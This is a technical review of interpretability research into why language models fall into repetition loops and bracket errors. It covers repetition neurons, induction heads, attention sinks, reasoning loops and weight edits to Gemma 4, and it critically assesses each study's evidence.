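This ability is part of how models normally work. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) cites earlier work in which ablating induction heads removed most of a model's in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. An active induction head during the constellation loop would therefore explain how the model copies "Volans", but not why it copies that name instead of giving a new one or ending the list.

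To find induction heads, Doan and colleagues fed the model random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated four times, and measured how much attention each head gave to the token due next. Because the tokens were random, the model could not use their meaning to guess the continuation. The score measures only where a head attends.

### Repetition neurons

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui searched the MLPs instead. They took the 1,000 looping texts they had collected from each model and gave every neuron a score:

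Δ = average activation over the 30 tokens after the loop began − average over the 30 tokens before.

They counted a loop as starting when the repeated sequence appeared for the second time, and called the highest-scoring neurons "repetition neurons". In all four models they tested, these neurons were most common in the last layer, with a smaller peak in the middle of the network.

A high score shows only that a neuron is more active once the text repeats, and the repetition could be causing that activity. Hiraoka and Inui therefore took 100 new looping texts from each model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where the loop began. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings, more than zeroing random neurons did. The models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

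They also tried the reverse on texts that had not looped, adding 1.0 to each neuron's activation from the 51st token onwards. This caused loops more often than doing the same to random neurons. In one example, about kitchen sink drains, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then copied sentences from before the edit. This suggests that the neurons promote copying from earlier text.

Hiraoka and Inui conclude that these neurons account for roughly 30 per cent of the repetition problem, but their experiment does not support so precise a figure. Other parts of the network may keep a loop going when these neurons are zeroed, in which case the neurons' normal share is larger. The random control is also weaker than it looks. Few neurons are active at any moment, so zeroing a random one often changes almost nothing, while zeroing a repetition neuron removes a large value. A fairer control would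 use equally active neurons from the same layers. In the reverse experiment, editing random neurons also produced many loops, so a loop that follows an edit does not prove that the edited neurons normally cause loops.

### The cost of removing them

Doan and colleagues ablated repetition neurons and induction heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B and measured what other abilities the model lost. In one task, the prompt gave ten labelled strings of letters, with labels such as "Foo" for a patterned string like X H X H and "Bar" for an unpatterned one like Z E W F. The model then had to label a new string. The table shows how much recall (the share of patterned inputs the model labelled correctly) fell across five such tasks.

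| Part ablated | Fall in recall on patterned inputs | Effect on loops in generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons, early layers | Under 2 percentage points | Negligible |
| 250 repetition neurons, middle layers | 2 to 7 points | Fewer loops |
| 250 repetition neurons, final layers | 38 to 68 points | Up to 40 per cent fewer loops |
| Top 3 per cent of induction heads | 53 to 77 points | Far fewer loops |

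In translation, ablating the final-layer neurons lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by 4 to 12 points, while ablating the middle-layer neurons lowered it by less than one point. Doan and colleagues therefore recommend targeting the middle layers to reduce loops. A benchmark that counted only the loops removed would rank the final-layer neurons higher and would not measure the drop in translation quality.

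The attention heads were harder to control. Removing random heads also stopped some loops, and removing more than the top 3 per cent of induction heads brought loops back.

When Doan and colleagues ablated the induction heads and the final-layer neurons together, recall fell by more than 90 per cent in three of the five tasks. They interpret this as a cascade in which the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. But if the neurons depended entirely on the heads, ablating the neurons as well should have reduced recall only slightly further. The extra loss suggests that the neurons also receive information about the pattern by another route. A direct test would be to ablate the heads and see whether the neurons' activity falls. Evidence from the layers only partly supports a close link between the two groups. *Repetition Neurons* found that they peaked in some of the same layers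 in Gemma-2B but showed no strong alignment in Pythia or LLaMA.

Yao and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to repetition in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025). Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of excessive text generation, that this work found directions in the activations that explicitly encode repetition. Like a repetition neuron, such a direction may only detect that the text is repetitive, so it needs the same tests before it counts as a cause.

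### The same loop from two kinds of prompt

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether identical repeated text can come from different processes. They used Pythia, a family of open models, and mainly the 1.4-billion-parameter version. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had the model continue each one by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The model fell into a loop in 82 per cent of cases. In smaller samples, the rate was 99 per cent for the 70-million-parameter version and 83 per cent for the 6.9-billion-parameter version.

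The sentences that led to loops became the "natural" prompts. For each one, Mahaut and Franzon made a second prompt containing only the looping text, written twice. The model continued the loop every time, so they could compare two runs that produced the same tokens from different starting points.

On the first pass through the loop, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability after a natural prompt but a much lower one after a copied prompt. The probability in the copied case rose steeply around the second pass, and both runs ended with probabilities close to 1.

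Mahaut and Franzon compared the attention heads by training a map that turns each head's output into a prediction of the next token. They then measured how much more strongly that prediction favoured the token that continues the loop than the most likely token that would break it, so a positive value favours the loop.

| Head | After natural prompts | After copied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | Peaks at the second lap, then fades | Stays high, at about 0.15 |
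| Layer 9, head 9 | Peaks at the second lap, then declines slowly | Declines faster, to below zero |
| Layer 8, head 12 | Settles at about 0.15 | Negative |
| Layer 10, head 2 | Never above 0.05 | Reaches about 0.15 |

The first two heads contribute to the loop in both conditions, but they start later after natural prompts. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that, once the model has written the sequence twice, its own output works like a copied prompt and sets off the same copying process. If so, the cause of a loop can change partway through. Each of the other two heads promotes the loop in only one condition. After natural prompts, nearly all the remaining heads slightly promote the loop, while after copied prompts most have an effect near zero and a few suppress the loop more strongly with each repetition.

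The two kinds of loop also respond differently to random sampling. In one example, a natural prompt advertising a free download of a Justice League film led the model to repeat a similar line about "Mortal Kombat: Legacy". With a little randomness, it repeated a line about the Justice League film instead, and with more randomness it stopped looping. When the prompt already contained the Mortal Kombat line, the model kept repeating it at every setting tested.

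This is good evidence that the internal processes differ, but weaker evidence about which heads cause the loops, because Mahaut and Franzon did not ablate any heads. A head can also affect the output through later heads, which a direct map from its output to the vocabulary may miss. The smallest Pythia relied on the same two heads in both conditions, and the researchers ran the largest at reduced numerical precision, so the clearest separation comes from one model. Continuing a copied prompt is also arguably the right response, since a person given the same line twice might write it a third time.

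Even so, the result changes how a benchmark should score answers. A tool might name layer 8, head 12 for one loop and layer 10, head 2 for another with exactly the same words, and be right both times. A study that found a different component in a different context is not enough to mark the tool wrong. The ground truth has to specify the model, the prompt and the stage of the loop, and the intervention that establishes it has to use the same conditions. The tool's answer can still be wrong. If it named layer 10, head 2 for a loop that followed a natural prompt, ablating that head in that run would test the claim.

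Repetition can also have other causes. Some of the distilled student models that lost their stop token repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Lazaridis and colleagues distinguish two loop mechanisms in Gemma 4 alone.

### A word that a model cannot keep repeating

The opposite failure has a more complete explanation. Certain models eventually drift into unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat one word many times. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace this to the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. The sink is usually the first token of the text. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so they have to go somewhere even when there is nothing useful to copy.

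In LLaMA-2, the attention sink forms in two stages. Heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. One or two neurons in an early MLP respond to that output by adding very large values to the token's vector. Later layers then attend heavily to the token.

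A long run of one word defeats the first stage. Suppose k other tokens come before n copies of the word, and none of them can receive more than c times as much attention as a copy. Their combined share of the attention is then at most

kc / (kc + n).

With k = 5, c = 10 and n = 1,000, this share of the attention is 50/1,050, or about 5 per cent. The rest goes to copies that all pass on the same information, because the model's position encoding affects how tokens match but not what they pass on. The average of identical vectors is the same vector, so the layer's output is close to what it would be if the word stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that the two outputs converge as n grows. The neurons then respond to the later copies as they would to a first token, and the model has many attention sinks where it should have one.

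The experiments support most of these steps. In LLaMA-2, the first layer's output for a word repeated 500 times was close to its output for the word alone. Yona and colleagues looked for the neurons that added most to the first token's vector. Setting these candidates to zero shrank the very large vectors at both the first token and the repeated ones. They also found such neurons in LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral, although the number of repetitions needed ranged from 450 in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in Llama 3.

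They also devised a patch that records the neuron's value at the second token, where no sink should form, and uses that value at every later position. The true first token keeps its sink. With the patch, LLaMA-2's scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than one point. LLaMA-1's score fell by 1.8 points on one benchmark, and Mistral's scores fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points on all five.

This account of repetition inside a network comes closer than the others to a settled mechanism. It explains why the fault occurs only after a long run of repeated tokens, names the neurons involved, and leads to a repair. The evidence is weakest for the last step, from the extra sinks to the wrong words. The ablation measured the size of the vectors, and Yona and colleagues show the patch working on examples but don't report how often the model drifted before and after it. They also kept only the candidate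 neurons whose ablation shrank the vectors on repeated tokens, so the shrinkage is partly a result of how they chose the neurons. Some words, such as "dust", do not form sinks in LLaMA-2 however often they appear, and the first layer's behaviour was specific to that model.

A benchmark could fairly test whether a tool can explain why the vectors of repeated tokens grow so large in LLaMA-2, but it has less basis for grading explanations of the text that follows. In one example, LLaMA-1 moved from the word "poem" to a passage on the United States in the nineteenth century, then repeated sentences from it in a loop. The attention sink may explain why the model moved away from "poem", but the later loop needs a separate explanation.

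### Reasoning loops as errors in learning

Loops in reasoning models often repeat a whole argument. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76 per cent of answers, and the 32-billion version in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent, while its teacher, the larger model that supplied its training examples, looped in 4 per cent. Pipis and colleagues attribute this gap to errors in learning, because a student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop about as often as the teacher.

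They built an artificial task to show how such errors could produce loops. A small Transformer has to travel through a graph from a start node to a goal. The start leads to a junction with five paths, only one of which reaches the goal. In the training examples, a traveller moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is easy to learn because the destination is written in the prompt. The right path out of the junction is hard to learn, and a model that cannot tell the five apart divides the 0.7 among them, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start is now the most probable move, and greedy decoding picks it every time. More generally, a loop forms when

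p > (1 − p)/n,

where p is the probability of returning and n is the number of paths the model cannot distinguish. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion.

The trained Transformer behaved much as the calculation predicts. It moved back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in 5 per cent of greedy runs, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20 per cent. Shortening the paths made the right one easier to learn and almost eliminated the loops.

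Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another version, the traveller picks a path at random, follows it to the end, and starts again if it was wrong. The model should have given each path a probability of 0.2, but it made small errors that persisted from one visit to the next. Its first choice was the same on 80 per cent of consecutive visits to the junction. Under greedy decoding, it kept returning to the same wrong paths and reached the goal in 44 per cent of runs. When the researchers changed the training examples to favour paths not yet tried, greedy accuracy rose to 100 per cent and the model repeated no path. These figures come from models the researchers retrained after correcting a mistake in how they had padded the training data.

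The artificial tasks show that both mechanisms can cause loops, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and trained again. It is less certain that these mechanisms cause the loops in real models. Pipis and colleagues examined one AIME problem on which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that the letters of a word are in alphabetical order. They cut the text where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations from the student model and 50 from its teacher. GPT-5 judged that 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight. This fits risk aversion, but it is a single problem, and the student and teacher differ in many ways besides what they failed to learn.

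### Reasoning loops as an impasse

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, study what happens inside a model as it begins to loop. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems, such as long division and logical paradoxes, chosen to provoke loops. They distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. Numerical loops occur in all kinds of models, but statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models.

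According to one account, a statement loop begins when the model gets stuck and keeps writing without finding a solution. It writes more and more sentences that open with words like "But" and "Wait", and its attention concentrates on these words. Once the text repeats, a second process sustains the loop. The model attends mainly to the first tokens and the most recent ones, and when the recent text is all repetition, this makes further repetition more likely. Numerical loops begin when a calculation produces a long run of similar digits that fills the recent text.

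The evidence that attention plays a role in looping is observational. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping runs with 50 normal ones and found that both the number of words such as "Wait" and the attention those words received peaked just before the loop. But a model that is stuck for any reason would probably write "Wait" more often, which would raise the total attention these words receive. To show that this attention drives the loop, Duan and colleagues would have to change it in runs that are about to loop.

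### Where the accounts conflict

The two explanations partly concern different levels. Poor learning could leave a model unable to find the next step, and attention to its own recent text could then keep it looping. Both groups also find that the model grows more certain as it repeats itself. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the graph task by making one in a thousand training examples an endless loop. The longer the trained model looped, the closer its probability of returning to the start came to one.

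Researchers disagree about whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues report that larger models in a family do, and *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) notes the same trend in failed attempts at AIME 2025. Duan and colleagues find no significant correlation with size and infer that loops come from the way models generate text rather than from limited capacity. Their results look different when the two kinds of loop are separated, as these LoopBench rates show.

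| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both families, as Pipis and colleagues would expect, but numerical loops become more common in Qwen3. Counting both kinds together hides this difference. The disagreement may be largely about which loops to count, though six models are too few to settle it.

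Neither account explains every case. Two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy AIME problems than on hard ones. Pipis and colleagues read the outputs and found that these models often solved the problem, then kept announcing that they were about to present the answer. Such a run has no obvious impasse, because the loop starts after the problem is solved.

*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026) provides evidence against the simpler explanation that models copy loops from their training examples. The study trained three models to review long stories on 14 criteria. When the training included written reasoning, between 9 and 14 per cent of the reviews were incomplete, and 89 per cent of these failures contained loops. Only 4 of the 237,271 training examples were as repetitive as a typical failure, so the models had not simply imitated these examples, although they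 may have learned to continue repetition from their original training data.

About 96 per cent of the loops occurred in three criteria that ask the model to list things. When two of the models looped on the same story, they usually did so at the same criterion, so the task seems to matter more than the model. Liu and colleagues also blocked a hedging phrase that often appeared in the loops, and the loop rate barely changed, from 14.5 to 13 per cent. This suggests that a phrase can be common in loops without causing them, although blocking "But" and "Wait" is a different intervention.

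### Signals before a loop

If the model's internal state changes before the text repeats, a tool could warn of a loop in advance. Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors of each sentence and used the averages to sort the sentences into 200 groups. In the loop they plotted, the model began to repeat its ideas, cycling through the same groups, while its wording still varied.

They turned this into an alarm. A linear probe gives each sentence i a score x, which is higher when the sentence resembles those in a loop, and the alarm keeps a running total:

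S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r).

Here r is the average score in normal runs, so the total grows only when scores stay unusually high. The alarm sounds after the total has stayed above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it detected 64 to 76 per cent of statement loops, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It also sounded in 24 to 34 per cent of normal runs.

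Duan and colleagues tested the alarm on sets in which about half the runs looped, and they describe this false-alarm rate as low. Loops were much rarer on AIME 2025, where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in under 7 per cent of answers. If the alarm performed as well there as on LoopBench, 1,000 answers would include about 67 loops. The alarm would catch 49 of them but would also sound in about 224 normal runs, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

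It is also unclear how much reading activations improves the alarm. Duan and colleagues compared it only with a version that sounds as soon as the total crosses the threshold. They report that the text at this stage already contains unusually many sentences beginning with "But" and "Wait", so a program that counted those words might give the same warning without access to the network.

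## An intervention test with held-out prompts and random controls: repetition loops in Gemma 4

Finding a component that is active during a loop is easier than showing that it matters on prompts that weren't used to find it. Lazaridis and colleagues tried to show the latter in four Gemma 4 models. They ranked components by attribution, edited the weights of the best candidates, and froze the edits. They then tested these edits on new prompts and random seeds, alongside edits to randomly chosen components. This is close to scoring a method for locating where in a network a behaviour arises, using a benign failure as the test case. However, they aimed to stop the loops, so most of their measurements evaluate the edits and only a few evaluate the ranking used to choose them.

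### Counting the loops

The study's detector uses separate rules for tight loops, in which a block of up to 40 tokens repeats exactly, and soft loops, in which successive lines match, ignoring list markers, capitalization and extra spaces. The repeated "Volans" entries are a soft loop.

The detector's precision of 0.878 and recall of 0.818 in the check against human readers are consistent with 36 real loops among 41 flagged outputs and eight missed loops. Editing the model can change how often the detector is wrong. One edited version of E2B wrote line after line beginning "Volans Australis Septentrionalis Meridionalis", but the line number and the last word kept changing. Neither of the detector's rules caught this, but a supplementary check did.

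The detector also flagged some good answers. When the 31B model lists the constellations, it often checks its work alphabetically and finishes with "(none)" for each of W, X, Y and Z. The detector treats these as four identical lines. In eight long runs flagged for this reason, the model went on to give a complete list. The detector also flagged five of eight shorter runs on the same prompt, and some of those may be false alarms of the same kind. If so, part of the 31B edit's apparent success came from removing a useful check.

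### From a captured loop to an edit

For each model, Lazaridis and colleagues began the search with a single looping answer, generated with the model's reasoning mode on. They first zeroed the attention or MLP output of each layer in turn and measured how far the probability of the next loop token fell. In E2B's loop, that token was "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", and its probability was 0.99997 before any zeroing. Zeroing the MLP in layer 13 cut it to 0.017, zeroing the attention in layer 14 cut it almost to zero, and zeroing the MLP in layer 15 cut it to 0.002, while zeroing either output in any other layer had little effect.

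They then scored the neurons in a candidate layer:

score(n) = − sum over positions p of [a(n, p) × g(n, p)].

Here a(n, p) is the activation of neuron n at position p, and g(n, p) is the gradient of the loop token's log-probability with respect to that activation. The score estimates how the log-probability would change if the activation dropped to zero. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 at one position contributes −0.2, so removing it there should cut the token's probability by about 18 per cent. Neurons with negative scores therefore promote the loop, and those with positive scores oppose it.

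The 26B model needed a different score because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to 8 of 128 small MLPs, called experts. Lazaridis and colleagues compared how often the router chose each expert before and during the loop. The three experts they later silenced received under 6 per cent of tokens before the loop and over 60 per cent during it. As with the repetition neurons, this shows only a correlation with looping.

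The researchers used the scores only to find candidate neurons. To choose among them, they edited the weights through which a neuron writes to the residual stream, by zeroing them (stripping), enlarging them, shrinking them or reversing their sign. They ran each promising edit on eight list-making prompts with eight random seeds, with reasoning on and off, and kept the edits that removed the most loops without lowering benchmark scores much.

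| Model | Selected edit | Loops in 64 runs, reasoning on | Loops in 64 runs, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Reverse one neuron, amplify another | 6 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| E4B | Strip three neurons | 6 → 0 | 8 → 2 |
| 31B | Strip 1,062 neurons | 13 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| 26B | Silence three experts | 6 → 2 | 4 → 1 |

Loops fell from 51 to 6 in 512 runs. With reasoning off, the one 31B run that had looped stopped looping, but a run with a different seed started, so the count stayed at one.

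The search on 31B suggests that different prompts activate partly different neurons. The model's lists of *Firefly* episodes tended to collapse into repeating the title "The Message", and its lists of *The Wire* episodes into repeating "The Detail". Removing only neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left 9 to 11 of 13 loops, while removing the top 1,000 for one prompt and the top 100 for the other left none. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that neurons that promote loops in general are not necessarily the right target. But the edits based on shared neurons removed only 10 to 33 neurons, so the size of the edit could explain much of the difference.

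### The frozen edits on new prompts

The held-out test used new seeds and six new prompts. Four were rewordings of prompts that had caused loops, and two asked for lists not used in the search (the US states and the chemical elements). Across the four models, the selected edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 runs, a 74 per cent fall, compared with 88 per cent on the search prompts. Most of the reduction came from E4B and 31B. Before editing, E4B had 18 of the 46 loops and E2B had only six.

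The 384 runs carry less information than their number suggests because they all come from the same six prompts. Runs on one prompt tend to loop or not loop together, so an interval for the reduction has to be computed by resampling whole prompts, not single answers. If we count each prompt once, as better or worse after the edit, an improvement on all six gives a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.03. If only the four reworded prompts ever looped, the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. The test also mostly covers new wordings of old questions, so it gives little evidence about loops in other kinds of writing.

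The search prompts alone would have overstated the effect of editing a single neuron. Reversing neuron 3513 in layer 10 of E2B removed all 13 loops on those prompts. In 96 held-out pairs of runs, one with the edit and one without, loops fell only from six to four, because the edit stopped five loops and started three.

An exact McNemar test asks whether a split of five to three could easily arise by chance. It ignores the pairs in which the edit made no difference to the verdict. If the edit had no real effect, each of the eight remaining pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of five or more heads in eight tosses is

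(56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 93/256,

and doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives 186/256, or 0.727. A useless edit would thus produce a split at least this uneven about 73 per cent of the time. On the search prompts the split was 13 to 0, for which the same formula gives 0.0002, but that number means little because the researchers had picked the edit for its effect on those very runs.

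The held-out result does not prove that the neuron is irrelevant either, because with eight changed pairs, only an eight-to-none split would have brought p below 0.05. But other measurements got worse. The number of answers that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81, and the average number of different items in a list fell from 50.4 to 45.8.

### Where a loop shows and where an edit works

In E2B, the layer test had pointed clearly to layers 13 to 15. But removing loop-promoting neurons in layer 15 was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled on a different constellation. Lazaridis and colleagues tried edits in every layer from 8 to 20 and found that only edits in layer 10, which the layer test had missed, could stop the loops reliably with a few neurons and little harm to benchmark scores. Zeroing neuron 3513 at the captured position changes the probability of "Scor" by less than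 0.0001.

They propose that the neuron gives a small push at every token, which adds up over hundreds of tokens until the list collapses. They did not run the direct test, which would be to reverse the neuron only in the part of the answer before the loop, then only in the part after it. Zeroing the three strongest loop-promoting neurons in layer 10 had left four of the 13 loops, so the selected edit does more than remove a signal. Reversing a neuron also adds a signal that the unedited model never produces.

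An earlier example of this gap comes from work on factual knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, a method that locates a fact by restoring parts of a disrupted computation and checking whether the model recovers the answer. The tracing results explain at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance in whether an edit succeeds, beyond what the choice of layer already explains.

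The rankings were unstable as well. Lazaridis and colleagues captured six loops from each model and repeated the attribution. The layer with the strongest ablation effect never matched the one they had originally selected. They also compared neuron rankings between loops from the same prompt, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.056 in E4B and 0.122 in 31B. The top 100 neurons overlapped by about 10 per cent in E4B and 20 per cent in 31B.

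The correlation probably makes the rankings look worse than they are, because most neurons hardly affect a loop and their order is largely noise. The overlap in the top 100 is more informative, and it is well above chance for layers with thousands of neurons. But an engineer who repeated the analysis with another seed would still get a mostly different top 100. Either the method is unreliable or the loops depend on different neurons, as loops from different kinds of prompt seem to in Pythia. Ablating the top neurons for one loop and checking whether this affects that loop more than the others would help distinguish these explanations. Lazaridis and colleagues were cautious and used full generations to choose their edits.

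### What the models did instead of looping

An answer that stops looping may still never finish. Lazaridis and colleagues describe "doom looping", in which a model repeatedly generates and rejects answers about a fact it cannot recall. In output about *The Wire*, for instance, 31B would give "The Detail" for the sixth episode, reject it, state that it was looping and start again. They ran the two larger models on three difficult prompts, with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Each row of the table groups 48 runs by how they ended. The repetition penalty is 1.15.

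| Model and setting | Repeating at the limit | Unfinished without a detected loop | Ended naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, unedited | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B, unedited with penalty | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited with penalty | 7 | 19 | 22 |
| 26B, unedited | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B, unedited with penalty | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited with penalty | 14 | 2 | 32 |

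Without the penalty, both edits reduced repetition, but fewer answers finished. The penalty seems to account for most of the increase in finished answers, although Lazaridis and colleagues regard it and the edit as complementary. In 26B, the penalty alone raised the number from 14 to 29, and adding the edit brought only three more. The same seeds appear at both length limits, so these small differences are weaker evidence than 48 separate runs would give.

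One edit made the 31B model worse at the constellation prompt. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the unedited model listed all 88 names in five of eight runs, while the edited model did so in only one. In the other seven runs, the edited model no longer made its alphabetical check and kept correcting itself.

Lazaridis and colleagues also tried to remove the self-correction in 26B by silencing experts that were active during phrases such as "Let's try again". The late loops stopped, but five of eight runs on the Pokémon prompt, which had not caused loops before, got stuck on "Zapdos". They infer that these experts do general checking and reasoning.

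They hypothesize that doom looping comes from missing knowledge, perhaps lost when Google compressed a larger model. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because E2B and E4B presumably store fewer episode titles than 31B, yet they ended naturally in at least 46 of 48 long runs. Something must also make the larger models keep generating. Giving 31B the correct titles in the prompt would test the role of knowledge without editing the network.

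### Editing compared with training

Training can also reduce loops without anyone locating a component. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes Antidoom, a method that finds the token where a loop begins and trains the model to prefer sensible alternatives there. Antidoom cut the loop rate on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 10.2 to 1.4 per cent in an early checkpoint of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model.

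On Qwen3.5-4B, Lazaridis and colleagues compared this training with a weight edit that reversed 100 neurons in layer 12. They trained one copy of the model with an early-stopping rule and another on all the examples, then ran every version on 400 prompts not used in the search or the training. The last column of the table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version | Loops, study's detector | Loops, Antidoom's detector | Removed loops that then ended naturally | GSM8K |
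|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74 | 181 | – | 88.2% |
| 100 neurons reversed | 42 | 104 | 57 of 111 | 95.2% |
| Training, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 68 of 181 | 89.8% |
| Training, full pass | 23 | 26 | 48 of 165 | 15.4% |

Training with early stopping clearly removed more loops, but most of the answers that no longer looped ran to the length limit. The full training pass shows that a model can loop less because it has become worse overall. On the unedited model, Antidoom's detector flagged 110 outputs that the study's own detector passed, generally because the repeated passage exceeded the study detector's 40-token limit.

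The training did not work on every model. On Gemma 4 E4B, it yielded only about 2,000 usable examples, and the number of held-out prompts that looped stayed at 18 of 96, as four loops disappeared and four new ones appeared.

The training changed Qwen's last five layers and its output layer, while the edit changed layer 12, and both reduced loops on the same prompts. Reducing loops by changing one part of the model is therefore poor evidence that the loops come from that part.

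### Whether a working edit locates a cause

To deal with this problem, Lazaridis and colleagues ran five matched random controls for each model. The selected edits did clearly better than the random ones in E4B with reasoning on and off, in E2B with reasoning off, and in 31B with reasoning on. They did not do clearly better in 26B or in E2B with reasoning on. In the E2B case, the unedited model never looped in the 48 held-out runs, so no edit could have improved on it. The 26B result is more damaging, because silencing other experts in the same layers may work about as well as silencing the selected ones.

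Five random edits are few for a statistical test. The selected edits also came from a search over layers, sizes and operations, while no such search was run for the random ones. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that optimizing the random edits too can remove the selected edits' advantage. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, where a probe had picked out 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. A standard edit worked much better at those heads than at random ones, which seemed to confirm the location. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five could be edited to make the model about as truthful as fine-tuning did.

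Edits that work well on new problems can have the same weakness. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra inspect and edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which usually ran out of tokens before finishing a mathematics problem. The best edit changed the output of one unit in layer 23 to push the model away from words like "Wait" and towards words like "Therefore". Accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 8 to 38 per cent.

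The controls and repeat searches, however, suggest that the unit was a convenient place to add a useful signal, not the cause of the model's failure to finish. On 48 development problems, the unedited model got 6 right and the edited model got 20. Deleting the unit gave 4, so its normal output was not holding the model back. Changing the unit's output by the same amount in a random direction gave 10. Astra repeated the search twice from the start and found two different edits to the same weight matrix, which raised held-out accuracy by 5 and 27 percentage points.

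By this standard, the best candidate for a known cause in the Gemma study is the set of three neurons in E4B. The edit only removes their output, and it reduced loops on reworded prompts and did so more than the random edits, with reasoning on and off. This is good evidence that the neurons help produce those loops, but not that they start them or that removing other neurons would work less well. A benchmark could test whether a tool ranks the three highly on these prompts, provided that it also counted as correct any other neurons whose removal worked equally well. It would favour gradient-based attribution, though, because Lazaridis and colleagues used that method to find the three neurons.

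## Unbalanced brackets and broken output formats

Syntax errors are more convenient for testing than loops because a rule often determines the correct next token, whereas a looping model could have continued correctly in many different ways. A line of Python that begins "print(str(str(454" needs three closing brackets, so an experimenter knows both the error and its correction. The failure also happens at one position in the text, which suits methods that explain the choice of a single token.

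### Counting closing brackets

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied bracket errors in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a comment such as "#print the string 454" and an unfinished line of code with one to four open brackets. Every model's vocabulary has a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so the right answer was always one token. For each number of brackets, the researchers used 350 prompts to study the models' components and tested on 150 others, which differed only in the three-digit number.

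All seven models were almost perfect with one or two brackets. The table shows their accuracy with three and four brackets, and how many of their attention heads met the reliability standard explained below.

| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets | Reliable heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 1 of 144 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 2 of 384 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 4 of 720 |
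| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 4 of 1,200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | 2 of 1,024 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% | 7 of 1,024 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% | 4 of 1,024 |

To score a component, the researchers multiplied its output by the matrix the model uses at the end to compute logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. This shortcut, known as the logit lens, shows which tokens the component directly pushes up or down. A component was correct on a prompt if it gave the right bracket token a logit at least as high as the other three. It counted as reliable, or "sound", if it was correct on at least 70 per cent of prompts for more than one number of brackets. Success on only one number is weak evidence, because a head that always pushed up the four-bracket token would get every four-bracket prompt right without counting anything.

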